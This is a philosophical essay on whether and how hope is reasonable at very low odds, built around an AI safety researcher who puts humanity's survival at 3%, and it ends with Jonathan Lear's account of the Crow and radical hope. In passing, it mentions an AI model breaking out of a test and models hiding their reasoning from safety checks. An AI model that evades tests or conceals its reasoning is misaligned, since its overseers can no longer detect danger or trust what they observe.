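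In earlier work, Kwong held that a person who hopes must see a way to the outcome and regard it as a real possibility. Bess might think that the scientists running the trial will make an unexpected breakthrough, or that her DNA will make her respond better to the drug. If Alan despairs, he accepts the odds but sees no such way.

The researcher can describe at least one way people could survive, in which her test works, companies use it, and they catch a dangerous model in time. But some people see no workable plan and give a figure like hers only because they might have misunderstood the problem. Yudkowsky was close to this position when he spoke of hoping for a miracle. On the standard account, someone in this position who wants people to survive hopes that they will. On Kwong's earlier account, that person may not, because "I could be mistaken about something" doesn't describe a way of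 surviving.

The number of people this rules out depends on how definite the way has to be. An unexpected breakthrough is hardly more definite than a miracle, so if it counts, almost anyone who thinks survival is possible can hope to survive, and Kwong's condition adds little to the standard account. If it doesn't count, the condition looks too strict. Suppose Alan's doctor phones one evening to say that another hospital has found something promising and that she will explain in the morning. Alan could go to bed full of hope without knowing what the hospital had found.

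### Attention to what is possible

Chignell thinks that hope depends on attention. In his example, Andy and Red agree that escape is possible and that the chance is one in a million, but Andy focuses on the possibility and Red on the odds. On Chignell's account, someone who hopes is disposed to focus on the outcome as possible, and its improbability, riskiness or wrongness doesn't tend to stand out more. When something of this kind does stand out more, Chignell says it "swamps" the possibility. Bess hopes because the possibility stands out for her. For Alan the long odds swamp it, so Chignell would have to say that Alan doesn't really hope, although in Martin's example Alan says he does.

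A person can have many gloomy thoughts and still be disposed to hope. Chignell imagines a father who hopes that his children will live to be at least eighty. He rarely thinks about it, and usually only when something such as climate change threatens their future. He still hopes, as long as he is disposed to focus on their long lives as something possible. Red, by contrast, may briefly see escape as possible when he talks to Andy, but he soon goes back to thinking about the odds.

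The researcher's disposition is hard to judge because her job is to study how things could go wrong. She may be like the father, gloomy at work but inclined at other times to think of survival as something that could still happen. If her mind always returns to the 97%, she despairs on Chignell's account, however hard she works. The account would also explain why it might matter whether she talks about a 3% chance of survival or a 97% chance of doom, since the two phrases express the same credence but direct attention to different outcomes. Chignell thinks people can often control how they focus on an outcome, and that by doing so repeatedly they can slowly change what they hope for.

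Fear is a problem for this account. Kwong imagines hearing on the radio about a fatal crash nearby involving a yellow SUV with black lightning stripes, just like the one a friend in the area drives. Kwong would think "I really hope it's not him" while strongly suspecting that it was. The likelihood of the friend's death would stand out far more than the chance that he was safe, so Kwong would not be hoping by Chignell's test, though most people would say this was hope.

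### Repairing the standard account

Milona thinks that the standard account needs only a small repair. A person's belief that the outcome is possible must also directly influence her desire for it, so that she tends to act and direct her attention as if the outcome might happen. Milona's example is Cynthia, who wants a slice of pie at a restaurant and assumes she will get one. When she hears that the kitchen often runs out late in the evening, her desire becomes a hope, and she flags down the waiter. In despair, the belief doesn't influence the desire in this way. A sports fan may admit that her team could win but be so sure it won't that she can't bring herself to watch. Her desire for a win is then a mere wish.

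Milona offers two explanations of how the two patients differ. The first is that they may not want a cure equally. A desire can be strong in how far it moves someone to act, how much it occupies her mind, or how it feels. If the thought of a cure keeps Bess going and does little for Alan, her desire may be stronger. If their desires are equal in all these respects, Alan hopes as much as Bess does and only views his hope differently. The second explanation is that Bess's desire responds to her belief that the drug might cure her, while Alan's responds to a belief that it won't.

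The researcher easily meets Milona's condition. She chooses projects by how much each would raise the chance of survival, so her belief that survival is possible affects what her desire leads her to do. She can also be frightened and sad, since Milona thinks hope is compatible with both. Her hope doesn't have to show every day, either. Milona describes a woman who dreams of working at a big-city art museum but seldom thinks about it until a job comes up and the desire takes over.

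Chignell objects that Milona's account applies to people who don't hope. Suppose a man at a reception wants a cigarette and knows that a generous friend has some. He keeps an eye on the friend all evening, but he has promised his spouse not to smoke, and he stays inside when the friend goes out. He has attended to the possibility of smoking, so on Milona's account he hopes to smoke, whereas Chignell thinks that he only wants to. Chignell also imagines Red despairing of escape while he watches Andy dig month after month. Neither example is decisive. The smoker might admit to half hoping that his friend would drag him outside, and a prisoner who can't stop watching a tunnel seems to have some hope. But if Chignell is right about Red, the researcher's close attention to every development in AI safety doesn't prove that she hopes.

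### Hoping and feeling hopeful

Kwong has since come to think that much of this dispute rests on an ambiguity. In *How to theorize about Hope*, Kwong observes that people can say without contradiction that they hope for something but aren't hopeful about it. A prisoner hours from execution may hope that the governor will pardon him while knowing that such pardons are extremely rare. A man who doesn't know the shop a tourist asks him about may sincerely hope that she finds it, yet give no thought to her chances. Kwong concludes that hoping is little more than being aware that one wants something one thinks possible, which is close to the standard account. Being hopeful, for Kwong, means having, on balance, good thoughts and feelings about the *chances* of getting it.

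On this view, Alan and Bess both hope for a cure, but only Bess is hopeful. Kwong reinterprets Meirav's and Martin's accounts, and his own earlier one, as explanations of why people are hopeful. The three accounts are then compatible, since Bess could say that God is looking after her, that a 1% chance is good enough *and* that the scientists may yet make a breakthrough. Someone who sees no workable plan for surviving AI would still hope to survive, but she would have one less reason to feel hopeful.

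It also follows that Alan can hope and despair at the same time. Milona and Stockdale think nobody can do this about the same outcome. The disagreement is partly about the word "despair". Kwong uses it for feeling bad about one's chances, while for Milona it involves losing the motivation to pursue what one wants. The researcher could despair in Kwong's sense and still do good work, but despair in Milona's sense would make it hard for her to get started.

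Kwong's distinction also helps explain the line attributed to MIRI's leaders, that they had given up hope but not the fight. The line makes more sense if it means they no longer felt hopeful, since people who keep fighting for survival presumably want it and think it possible, and so still hope for it.

Being hopeful is not quite the same as being optimistic, although Kwong grants that people sometimes use the words interchangeably. Someone with excellent odds in a prize draw may still not feel hopeful, because she thinks she always has bad luck. Bess is hopeful with a chance of under 1%, because she sees it as a possibility of a cure. Kwong describes this as feeling good about her chances, but it may be more accurate to say she is glad to have a chance at all. The researcher could be glad that her own figure is 3% and not zero, and still think 3% is terrible. She would probably feel hopeful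 on balance some weeks and not others, even if she never stopped hoping that people would survive.

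## When hope is reasonable at very low odds

The researcher's hopefulness partly follows the news. A good trial result can lift it, and a report of an AI model breaking out of a test can destroy it within days. Philip Pettit thinks people can protect themselves from such swings by hoping deliberately. He compares this kind of hope to the way sensible people budget for building work (*Hope and Its Place in Mind*, 2004).

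### Hope as a resolve

Homeowners who have agreed on a price of $100,000 with a builder often hear that they should plan on paying $110,000. They can do this without believing the figure, as Bratman's construction manager does with her budget. Planning on $110,000 protects them from an overrun and keeps their plans steady. If timber gets cheaper, they stick to that figure and don't order a better kitchen. A homeowner who knew decision theory could instead assign an overrun a large negative utility and calculate the best plan. Pettit prefers the simple rule because most people don't know their own probabilities and utilities, and because they would have to redo the calculation with every new piece of evidence.

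Pettit thinks people can do the same in the other direction. Someone who wants an outcome but thinks it so unlikely that she might lose heart can resolve to act as if it will happen, or as if it has a good chance of happening, and keep to this through good news and bad. Pettit calls this substantial hope and describes it as "cognitive resolve". It saves people from reconsidering what to do whenever their beliefs shift, as a plan does when their desires shift. Pettit regards optimism as a habit of forming rosy beliefs, perhaps without noticing, whereas someone with substantial hope knows what she is doing and can say so.

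Pettit claims a fairly modest benefit for hope. Many people find a 10% chance of success so depressing that they work badly and make success even less likely. Suppose a project has a 10% chance if its leader works as well as she can and a 4% chance if she is demoralised. Hope brings the chance back to 10%, but no higher. Confidence made James's climber jump better, whereas hope only keeps sadness from making this leader work worse. So people who already work well at bad odds, as the researcher does, have little to gain from it.

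Pettit takes the building example from Bratman and treats substantial hope as a form of acceptance, in which a person acts on the premise that things will go well or may well do so. If the researcher acts as if people will survive, she has no reason to work on their survival. Pettit's weaker version suits her better, because it lets her act as if she had a good chance of bringing survival about. She could act as if her test would add five percentage points to the chance of survival when she believes it would add half a point. That might motivate her to work, but it would be a bad premise for choosing projects, because her test would look better than another project that would really add a full point. She would have to put the premise aside whenever she decided what to work on.

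### Objections to the resolve

Döring (2014), in *What May I Hope?*, objects that precaution and hope can recommend opposite plans in the same situation. Suppose a homeowner thinks a renovation will probably put her in debt. She fears debt, so as a precaution she should plan for it. But she also wants to stay out of debt and finds her poor chances disheartening, so on Pettit's account she should hope, which means spending as if she will stay out of debt, and that could bankrupt her. Döring prefers the proverb "hope for the best, prepare for the worst" and thinks it fits Pettit's own examples better. For example, a seriously ill patient may agree to treatment that could kill him, which would be foolish if he were acting as if he were certain to recover.

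This objection works against acting as if success is certain. It works less well against acting as if success has a good chance, since a patient with a good chance of recovery may still need the treatment to recover. But even this weaker resolve seems unnecessary for hope, as Martin's point about patients like Bess suggests. Milona (2020), in *Philosophy of Hope*, imagines Bess preparing for her death to spare her family trouble while still hoping for a cure. Pettit seems to have described a way people can sustain hope, rather than what hoping is.

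Döring also thinks that Pettit gives reasons of the wrong kind. If a bridegroom's only reason to hope that his marriage will succeed is that hoping is good for him, he has a reason to *make himself* hope, but he has missed what makes a marriage worth hoping for. This objection doesn't apply to the researcher, who may find hope useful but hopes for survival because she wants people to live.

A more serious worry is self-deception. Pettit answers that a homeowner can openly say that she trusts her builder's price but is planning on a higher one, and that a hopeful person can be just as open. But Pettit also allows hopeful people to refuse to hear a full account of the evidence against them, because their hope might not survive it. The homeowner can hear everything about her builder and still plan on $110,000. A researcher who can't bear to read the latest test results is shielding her hope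 from evidence, even if she never lies to herself. Her mistakes could also do more harm than those of the homeowner, who ends up with $10,000 to spare if she wrongly plans on the higher price.

### When people may hope

In *Hope and Reasons*, Moellendorf (2020) asks when people may hope and whether they ever have to, but leaves open what hope is. Some hopes are wrong because of what they are for, as when Confederate patriots hoped that Robert E. Lee would win at Gettysburg. Others are unreasonable because the outcome is too unlikely. Moellendorf's example is hoping that Angela Merkel will become president of the United States, which would take a constitutional amendment because she isn't an American citizen by birth. Nobody could object to what the researcher hopes for, so the question is whether a 3% chance is high enough to make the hope reasonable.

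Moellendorf sets no fixed minimum odds for reasonable hope, because the evidence people need depends on what they lose by hoping. A patient who loses little by hoping for a cure may hope at very poor odds. She loses more if she daydreams about recovery when she should be making her will. Hoping for victory can also lead a political campaign to choose a strategy that risks a crushing defeat, in which case the campaigners need better evidence that they can win. Moellendorf worries about activists who turn down modest reforms because they hope for something grander. A campaigner for a worldwide halt to AI development would make this mistake if she opposed a safety testing law as too weak when it was all she could get.

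When people disagree about whether the odds are good enough for hope, Moellendorf puts the burden of proof on the critics. He takes the opposite rule seriously, since hoping has drawbacks and it is hard to see what anyone does wrong by not hoping. But hope can also relieve anxiety and help people act together, so he concludes that people may hope until somebody shows that the odds are too low. This helps the researcher, who could not prove that the odds are 3% rather than 1%. The same rule would be a bad one for releasing AI models, because a company that hopes its new model is safe should have to show that it is, rather than leave critics to prove that it isn't. Moellendorf could agree, because releasing a model is an action, unlike hoping that it is safe.

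Moellendorf thinks that people are never required to hope, except perhaps when they would otherwise be too frightened to do the rational thing. He imagines a choice between two plans. The first has a benefit of 100, a cost of 20 and a 30% chance of success, and the second has a benefit of 20, a cost of 2 and a 70% chance. He subtracts the cost from the benefit and multiplies by the chance, which gives 24 for the first plan and 12.6 for the second. Someone who shrinks from the first because it will probably fail may need hope to choose it. But this arithmetic assumes that she pays the cost only if she succeeds. If she pays it either way, as people who spend years on a research project do, the values are

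0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 and 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12,

and the cautious choice is better. So hope is a remedy only for people whose fear is excessive, and Moellendorf concedes that they seldom have clear enough figures to tell.

Other attitudes can often bring the same benefits as hope. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised people to want whatever happens, which may calm them as well as hope does, and solidarity can keep a movement together. Hope also can't always get people to cooperate. If two AI companies would each like to slow down provided that the other does, and each hopes that the other will, they may both take the risk. But Moellendorf illustrates the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. If each company would rather race ahead while its rival slows down, hoping that the rival will slow down gives it no reason to do the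 same. It would need a different motive, such as a sense of duty or fear of a penalty.

### What hoping gives people and what it costs them

In *The value of hope*, Bovens (1999) holds that hoping involves picturing what it would be like to get what one wants. These pictures are pleasant in themselves, and thinking about another person's good fortune is part of loving them, so hope can be worth having even when it can't affect the outcome. People can also learn what they want by hoping. In a 2021 chapter by Bovens, a journalist who hopes for a Pulitzer Prize comes to see that she really wants a rewarding professional life, and that there are better ways to get one. If the researcher pictured a world that had survived, she might notice that she didn't much care whether her own test had saved it.

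Bovens also thinks that hope gives people the courage to take good gambles. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused a single toss but said he would accept a hundred. He would have gained $50 per toss on average, and over a hundred tosses his chance of losing money was less than 1 in 2,000. Bovens thinks the colleague should have taken the single toss too, unless he was short of money, and that hope would have helped by making him think about the $200. Fear is useful in the opposite case, when people are so excited by what they could win that they don't notice a bet is bad.

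The researcher can attempt several projects in her career and expect one or two to work, which is some comfort when each is likely to fail. The same reasoning offers no comfort about survival, because humanity doesn't get repeated attempts at it.

Hope can also be harmful. Someone who hopes that a mark on her skin is harmless may put off seeing a doctor, and a company that hopes alignment will be easy may put off checking whether it is. Bovens suggests that disappointment hurts more after hoping because people feel they have lost the future they had pictured. Hope can become an obsession. Bovens thinks that some people hope without any of these harms, but he doubts that people have much control over whether they hope.

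### Whether there is a minimum probability

Nearly all philosophers who write about hope allow people to hope for extremely improbable things. Chignell mentions an exception, Palmqvist. Palmqvist thinks a prisoner with a one-in-a-million chance of escape can't hope for it, because it isn't a live possibility, and changes the odds in the example to one in twenty. Chignell sees no reason for the change. If one in twenty were the minimum, the researcher could not hope at 3% but could at 6%, a revision within her margin of error. It is hard to believe that she would gain and lose hope that way.

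Whether *reasonable* hope needs a minimum probability is more controversial. If Moellendorf is right that the downsides matter, the same odds can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. At 10%, a patient can reasonably hope that a treatment with mild side effects will work, and can take it because of that hope. At 3%, the researcher can reasonably hope that people will survive and devote her career to it, but she shouldn't adopt a plan that does great harm if they are going to die anyway or if someone else would have saved them. At one in a million, a person can buy a lottery ticket and enjoy the thought of winning, but she would be foolish to quit her job.

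When the stakes are very high, even a tiny chance of making a difference can be worth some effort. Raising humanity's chance of survival by one in a million would save 8,000 people on average. But it is hard to know whether such a chance exists. The odds can't be calculated as they can for a lottery, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an AI catastrophe from a one-in-a-billion chance, or from a slight chance of causing one. Hope at such low odds rests on little more than being unable to rule something out. *Is There a Problem with False Hope?*, an article about medicine, calls a hope false if nothing can justify it epistemically. By that standard, a patient who knows that her chance is 3% need not have a false hope, but a patient who hopes because her doctor let her believe it was 30% probably does.

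### Two responses to bad odds

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe distrust hope even at 3% odds. Ruby (2025), in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, compares the situation to having a terminally ill relative, except that everybody has the illness. Ruby had recently become a parent and could not promise that the child would reach adolescence. Ruby nevertheless rejects any comfort that would make a belief less stark, including the hope that comes from thinking "there's a chance". Ruby believes the world is in danger because too many people believe what is pleasant and convenient, and doesn't want to do the same.

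Ruby also suspects that some people who say 3% have a gut feeling that their chances are much higher. The guide cites, from memory, a remark by Yudkowsky that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance. The remark is an opinion with no data behind it, and Ruby isn't sure it applies. If it does, people who tell themselves there is still a chance may be doing what Pettit recommends without knowing it, so they could not be open about it as Pettit requires.

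Yet Ruby keeps working, to create "space for miracles". Ruby thinks the work probably won't help, but that one of the assumptions behind the pessimism could be wrong, or humanity could have better luck than it deserves, and people should be ready to take advantage if so. The guide suggests a 3% or 5% chance that things go well. In the comments, Ruby puts doom at perhaps 90–95% and adds that odds of nine to one already feel like "that's what's happening". Ruby also resists the temptation to round this up to certainty. Extreme pessimism can be a comfort too, because certain doom can be easier to live with than uncertainty, and bad news hurts less when people already expect the worst.

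Zac Hatfield-Dodds left Australia and an unfinished PhD to work at Anthropic. *Concrete Reasons for Hope About AI* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2023) argues that despair is of no use and points to encouraging facts. Methods for making language models helpful and harmless were working better than expected, and researchers were making progress in understanding what happens inside models. Developers could test a model during training and stop if it behaved worryingly. If one company found something really alarming, Hatfield-Dodds expected the others to agree to pause. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 has since made it look less likely that companies will notice danger in time.

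One reader asked for a second list, this time of the truths Hatfield-Dodds had left out because they didn't encourage hope. Hatfield-Dodds denied choosing facts that way but gave some discouraging ones. Hatfield-Dodds considered a 95% chance of human extinction within their lifetime credible, found a p(doom) of 10% less credible than one of 90%, and put the chance of having good enough tools for understanding AI models by the time people really needed them at between 0 and 40%. Hatfield-Dodds described hope as an attitude to the facts, not a claim about them. This is a good defence of the hope, but the essay also concludes that high confidence in doom is unjustified, which Hatfield-Dodds acknowledged is a claim about the facts. The researcher could share the hope without accepting that conclusion.

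Ruby and Hatfield-Dodds give fairly similar odds. Ruby's figures for survival range from 3% to 10%, and Hatfield-Dodds, who declined to give a narrow estimate, finds figures like these credible. They disagree more about how people will behave. Ruby expects regulation to fail because companies will find ways around it, while Hatfield-Dodds thinks that people respond to evidence.

If Ruby and Hatfield-Dodds both put the odds of survival at exactly 3%, part of their remaining disagreement would be about the word "hope". On the standard account, Ruby does hope for survival, though perhaps without being hopeful in Kwong's sense. Ruby objects to letting hope distort one's beliefs, and so does Hatfield-Dodds, who calls an accurate view of the situation vital.

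Ruby and Hatfield-Dodds would still disagree about how much attention to give doom. Ruby thinks nearly everyone looks at it too little, and would rather err by looking too much. Hatfield-Dodds wanted to "rebalance the emotional scales" for AI safety researchers who were already looking at it a great deal. Both could be right, since they have different people in mind. One commenter on Ruby's guide thought looking so hard at doom resembled a compulsion, and suggested spending a few minutes in private imagining that p(doom) was close to zero. Ruby does accept some ways of shifting attention, such as keeping a gratitude journal, because it puts good things alongside the bad, but not losing oneself in video games, because that pushes the bad out of sight. A list of reasons for hope could do either, depending on whether its readers still remember the reasons for fear.

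### Keeping hope from changing the odds

The main danger of hope is that people who look for ways to succeed notice the evidence that they will succeed. Bovens gives two explanations of how hope turns into wishful thinking. Vividly imagining a good outcome may make it harder to tell fantasy from reality. People also learn that hope helps with some things, such as jumping a creek, and then assume it helps with things it can't affect, such as the weather for a picnic.

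Small lapses of attention can add up quickly, even if the researcher fairly weighs everything she notices. Suppose that every month brings one piece of good news, which should double the odds of survival, and one piece of bad news, which should halve them. After five months she should still be at 3%. But if she overlooks three of the five bad items, she doubles the odds five times and halves them only twice, and ends up at about 20%. If she overlooks three of the good items instead, she ends up at about 0.4%.

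She can guard against this by writing down her odds, with the date and her reasons. If her estimate rises from 3% in the winter to 20% in the spring, she can look for the news that changed her mind and ask what else might have influenced her. Nobody can check her 3% against a record of past extinctions, but she can test her judgment by recording predictions about smaller matters, such as whether two governments will sign an agreement by December. If she gives twenty such events a 20% chance each and only one happens, she has probably been too hopeful.

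She can also decide in advance what would make her change course. For example, she might plan to abandon her test if it misses hidden reasoning in four of the next five models. This fits Pettit's resolve, because she can still ignore the daily ups and downs while knowing which results should change her plan. Hatfield-Dodds proposes a stricter rule, that companies training powerful models should stop unless they have a strong positive case for safety. Under that rule, a hopeful developer can't continue just because there has been no bad news.

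Critics can supply evidence the researcher has missed, as the reader who asked Hatfield-Dodds for a second list tried to do. She could ask a colleague who thinks her project is hopeless to make the case every three months, and get on with her work in between. She should also ask somebody who thinks 3% is far too low, because some of the evidence she has missed may be encouraging.

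## Jonathan Lear's radical hope

The researcher can write down her odds of survival and revise them as news arrives because she knows roughly what survival would be. In *Radical Hope*, the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear (2006) asked how anyone should face the possibility that their culture will collapse. He worked out an answer from the history of the Crow, a Native American people of the northern plains, who hoped without knowing even roughly what survival would be.

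### "After this nothing happened"

The Crow hunted buffalo across what is now southeastern Montana and northern Wyoming, and fought the Sioux and other peoples for the territory. By the mid-1880s hunters had killed nearly all the buffalo, and the United States government had confined the Crow to a reservation and outlawed war between tribes. In the late 1920s the last great Crow chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to a white writer, Frank Linderman. Toole notes that they spoke through a translator a few years before Plenty Coups died in 1932. Plenty Coups talked freely about his youth but would say almost nothing about the reservation. He said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts "fell to the ground", and "After this nothing happened."

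Taken literally, Plenty Coups's statement is false. He married, moved to the reservation and testified before Congress several times, according to an essay on AI and cultural loss in the American magazine *The Point*. Depression could explain his words, but Lear did not want to settle for that explanation. Lear said in an interview, the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, that he had asked what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was trying to say something true. He did not claim to know what Plenty Coups meant. Lear's account is therefore an interpretation that makes sense of the words, and is not evidence of what most Crow people felt.

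The interpretation depends on a practice called counting coups. A Crow warrior counted a coup when he struck an enemy with his coup-stick, took a living enemy's weapons, or stole a horse tied up inside an enemy camp. In the version that matters most to Lear, the warrior planted his stick in front of the enemy and had to hold that line or die there. Nomadic hunters can't fence their land, so their warriors had to make rivals recognise a boundary that moved with the herds. The philosopher Charles Taylor, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 2007, thinks this explains why the Crow honoured this kind of bravery above others.

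On the reservation a man could still push a stick into the ground, but however brave he was, he would not have been counting coup, because he had no enemy to warn and no hunting ground to defend. If he took a horse from a Sioux camp, he was a thief, and the local police dealt with him. Lear compares two customers who want a buffalo burger. One orders it and hears from the waiter that the last buffalo is dead. The other lives at a time when restaurants no longer exist, so nothing she could say would count as ordering. A warrior in the old days who planted his stick and failed to hold the line was like the first customer. A man on the reservation was like the second, because he could no longer attempt the act and so could not fail at it either.

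For the Crow, Lear thinks, an event mattered if it belonged to a story about hunting, fighting or preparing to do either. When they could no longer hunt or fight, they lost the concepts they needed to tell such a story. Their days were still full of events, but Lear thinks nothing happened to them in the sense that nothing they did could be part of such a story.

Taylor suggests that people in modern societies may find this hard to imagine because their lives have more separate parts. If concerts disappeared, a violinist would lose what she cared about most, but she could still be a wife, earn money or join a political movement. A Crow warrior had no other career, and he could hardly be a father as he understood it if he had no warrior's skills to pass on. War shaped the lives of women and children too. Parents named girls as well as boys after famous exploits, and women drew honour from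 their husbands' deeds. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman who raised children on the reservation, told Linderman, "I am trying to live a life that I do not understand."

### The dream of the chickadee

When Plenty Coups was nine or ten, he went into the mountains to seek a vision, as Crow boys usually did. *Radical Hope*, Stanley Hauerwas and David Toole's review of Lear's book in The Christian Century, recounts what he saw. All the buffalo disappeared into a hole in the ground, and spotted cattle came out in their place. Then a storm flattened a forest, leaving only the tree where the chickadee lived, a small bird that listens well and learns from the successes and failures of others. The elders took the dream to mean that the buffalo would disappear forever and whites would take over the country, but that the Crow might keep their lands if they learned to listen as the chickadee does.

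In Lear's view, the dream let the Crow believe both that their standards of honour and shame were about to become useless and that they might find new ones if they paid attention. Someone who believes both can't hope for a particular way of living, because the only good lives he knows how to describe belong to the world that is ending. But he can commit himself to the possibility that some good life will emerge and that he will learn to recognise it. Lear calls this hope radical because it aims at "a future goodness that transcends the current ability to understand what it is".

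Plenty Coups did not know what would count as a good outcome for the Crow. This is different from knowing what one hopes for but not how it will happen. A patient whose doctor phones with unexplained good news, for example, knows that she wants a cure and doesn't know only how it will be achieved.

Plenty Coups also had ordinary hopes, which guided much of what he did. He wanted the Crow to keep their land and stay together, and he could describe both aims. He allied the Crow with the US army against the Sioux and Cheyenne, and said he did so because he thought it was the only way to save the country, not out of love for white people. He led his people into farming and urged the young to go to university so that whites could not use their knowledge to oppress the Crow. In the early twentieth century he took several delegations to Washington, where they successfully lobbied for the Crow to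 keep control of large territories.

### Courage and wishful thinking

Lear uses Aristotle's account of courage to show that Plenty Coups's hope was not wishful thinking. Aristotle placed courage between cowardice and rashness, and thought people displayed it best on the battlefield. Lear keeps the two extremes but does not tie courage to battle. On his thinner account, a courageous person pursues what is good while seeing her situation clearly and admitting that she may have misunderstood what the good is. Plenty Coups would have been a coward if he had refused to see that the old life was over, and rash if he had led his men into a last battle because it felt better than waiting. Lear thinks everyone needs this kind of courage to some degree, because people long for things they only partly understand.

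Sitting Bull, the Sioux chief whose people defeated General Custer in 1876, considered it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. He later supported the Ghost Dance, a religious movement whose followers danced to make the whites disappear and bring back the buffalo. Plenty Coups opposed it. Lear says the two chiefs had, in a sense, the same dream of ghostly buffalo, but Plenty Coups took it to mean that the herds were gone and Sitting Bull that they were returning. Lear thinks Sitting Bull's followers mistook a wish for reality, because they expected the world to change without taking any practical step that could change it. Police killed Sitting Bull when they came to arrest him, and the last of his people surrendered.

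Lear says he does not want to decide which chief was right, but Taylor thinks his account favours Plenty Coups, and it is hard to read it otherwise. Some of the support comes from the outcome, since Lear considers it arguable that the Crow did better by following the dream than they would have by any other strategy. But a good outcome is weak evidence that the hope was reasonable when Plenty Coups adopted it, because reckless gamblers sometimes win. The facts he could see at the time, such as the settlers' numbers and what had happened to the tribes that fought them, are stronger evidence.

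The comparison is also a little unfair to Sitting Bull. He hoped for something definite, the return of the buffalo, and everyone could see that it did not happen. It is much harder to show that a hope has failed when the hope is only that something good will emerge, in a form nobody can describe.

### Whether anyone could tell that the hope had come true

In *The fate of a warrior culture*, the philosopher Sherman asks Lear what it means for a nation to go on after it has lost the concepts it lived by, and what it would mean for it to stop. If nobody can answer these questions, radical hope may be compatible with anything that happens.

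Lear later saw what he took to be an answer. Nina Sanders, a Crow curator, spent about a year fighting over the design of an exhibition of Crow art at the Field Museum in Chicago, the first there with a Crow curator. At the celebration afterward, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear said in the Notre Dame interview that Plenty Coups could not have imagined this in the 1880s, but would have understood it if he had lived to see it. So the hope could be tested after all, though only after a century and only by Crow people who remembered the old practice. It could also have failed, since nobody could have said those words to Sanders if the Crow had died out, or had scattered and forgotten.

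### Critics of Lear

Taylor accepts that people can hope to come through a disaster without knowing what coming through will be like, and he thinks all religious hope has this form. But he doubts that anyone can sustain such a hope without faith in something they can name, whether God, history or human resilience. Plenty Coups had such a faith, because the Crow believed that God protected them. Lear holds that radical hope doesn't need a belief in Providence. These positions are compatible if Lear is describing what the hope is and Taylor is asking what sustains it. A researcher without any such faith could still have radical hope, but if Taylor is right, she might not be able to sustain it for long.

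Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, argues that Lear confuses a way of life that has become impossible with one that has become unintelligible. Someone whose lover has died finds the old life impossible but still longs for it. Someone who has fallen out of love can't understand what she ever saw in the man, and would be embarrassed to have him back. Dreyfus says that both customers in Lear's buffalo burger example have met an impossibility, since both can still miss the burgers. To find ordering one unintelligible, a customer would have to become a crusading vegetarian, disgusted that anyone had ever wanted to. Dreyfus then asks whether Plenty Coups, when he laid his coup-stick in the grave of the Unknown Soldier, was saying that a life of heroic fighting was no longer possible, or whether he could no longer see why anyone would fight over land and scalp people.

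In *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009), Lear replies that people overlook a breakdown in practical intelligibility because they think about it in terms of theoretical reason. An old warrior can understand counting coups well enough to explain it to Linderman, and a historian can understand it from a book, but neither can use it to decide what to do tomorrow. This distinction saves Lear's main argument, because a person who can't use any of her standards to guide her life needs new ones even if she remembers the old ones fondly. But Dreyfus seems right about what Plenty Coups felt. If his people's hearts fell to the ground, they had not stopped loving the old life, so radical hope has to allow for a good deal of grief and nostalgia.

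Other critics object that Lear makes surrender look admirable. Taylor considers whether cooperating with the US government was collaboration, in the sense the word acquired in Nazi-occupied Europe, and notes how often the American and Canadian governments broke their agreements. But he answers that Plenty Coups cooperated knowing that he could never wholly trust the government, and that he encouraged young Crow to study and lobbied in Washington so that the tribe could defend itself. Hauerwas and Toole, who are harsher, call Lear's insights "unwittingly parasitic upon genocide" because he uses the Crow to teach courage to modern Americans, whose culture destroyed the Crow. As Christians, they also object to Lear's preference for Plenty Coups's pragmatism over Sitting Bull's martyrdom.

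Lear invites the first complaint when he writes that he is not primarily concerned with what actually happened to the Crow. He has since visited the reservation regularly and made lasting friends there. When he first spoke at its college, an elder asked him who his people were. He said he was Jewish, and the audience wanted to know how the Jews had avoided extinction, because no one there knew whether the Crow would exist in fifty years. Some of the people the book describes evidently found its subject useful, though this doesn't prove that the book is fair.

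The complaint about accommodation is harder to answer. The alliance helped the Crow partly at the expense of the Sioux, who also had a way of life to lose. *Hearing Native Voices*, a school lesson from the Montana Office of Public Instruction, is more even-handed, presenting both the leaders who resisted and those who cooperated as doing what they thought best in their circumstances. Radical hope is compatible with either choice, since someone committed to an unknown future good could fight or negotiate. Plenty Coups favoured negotiation because he judged that fighting would fail.

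### Extinction and life without control

Radical hope requires someone to live through the disaster, try out new ways of living and eventually find words for what is good about them. If AI kills everyone, nobody can do this, so radical hope can't be about what follows extinction. The researcher also doesn't need radical hope to hope that extinction won't happen. She already understands why survival is good, so her hope for it is ordinary, even if she has no idea what could bring it about. The hope for a miracle that Yudkowsky spoke of was ordinary in the same way, like the hope of the patient waiting for her doctor rather than that of Plenty Coups.

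Someone could stretch Lear's idea into a hope that AI systems themselves will achieve some good that humans can't understand. That hope would be dangerous, because people could use a good that nobody can describe to excuse anything. According to The Point, some technology founders already talk as if humanity were a primitive tribe to give up for a greater good that they barely specify. Plenty Coups hoped for his own people, in response to a disaster that others had caused. A developer who used the same words would be causing the disaster and asking everyone else to hope.

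Lear's account fits better if people survive but lose control of their societies, or lose the work and purposes that organised their lives. Some people count such a future as doom too. Lear thought every culture has a blind spot because its members can't conceive of its collapse, and AI safety may have a similar one. Its researchers can describe extinction in some detail, but few try to describe a world in which people are alive but words like "career" or "election" have no use.

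The Point's essay attempts this with merit. People in modern societies argue constantly about who deserves praise and reward, and the essay compares merit to counting coups because people use it to decide what is honourable. If machines can write essays, computer programs and love letters, and people come to care only whether the result works, then doing the work yourself becomes a hobby, like using a typewriter. The worry goes beyond cheating, because people can catch someone claiming credit she hasn't earned only while they still agree on what earning it means.

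The essay concedes that modern societies have nothing like the unity of Crow life, and there is some evidence against the fear it raises. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, yet people still admire human champions, and tournaments punish players who secretly use a computer. Merit in chess has kept its meaning because chess players decided to keep machines out of the contest. This would be harder to do outside games. A hospital that kept AI out so that its doctors could earn their praise would harm its patients if the AI diagnosed them better.

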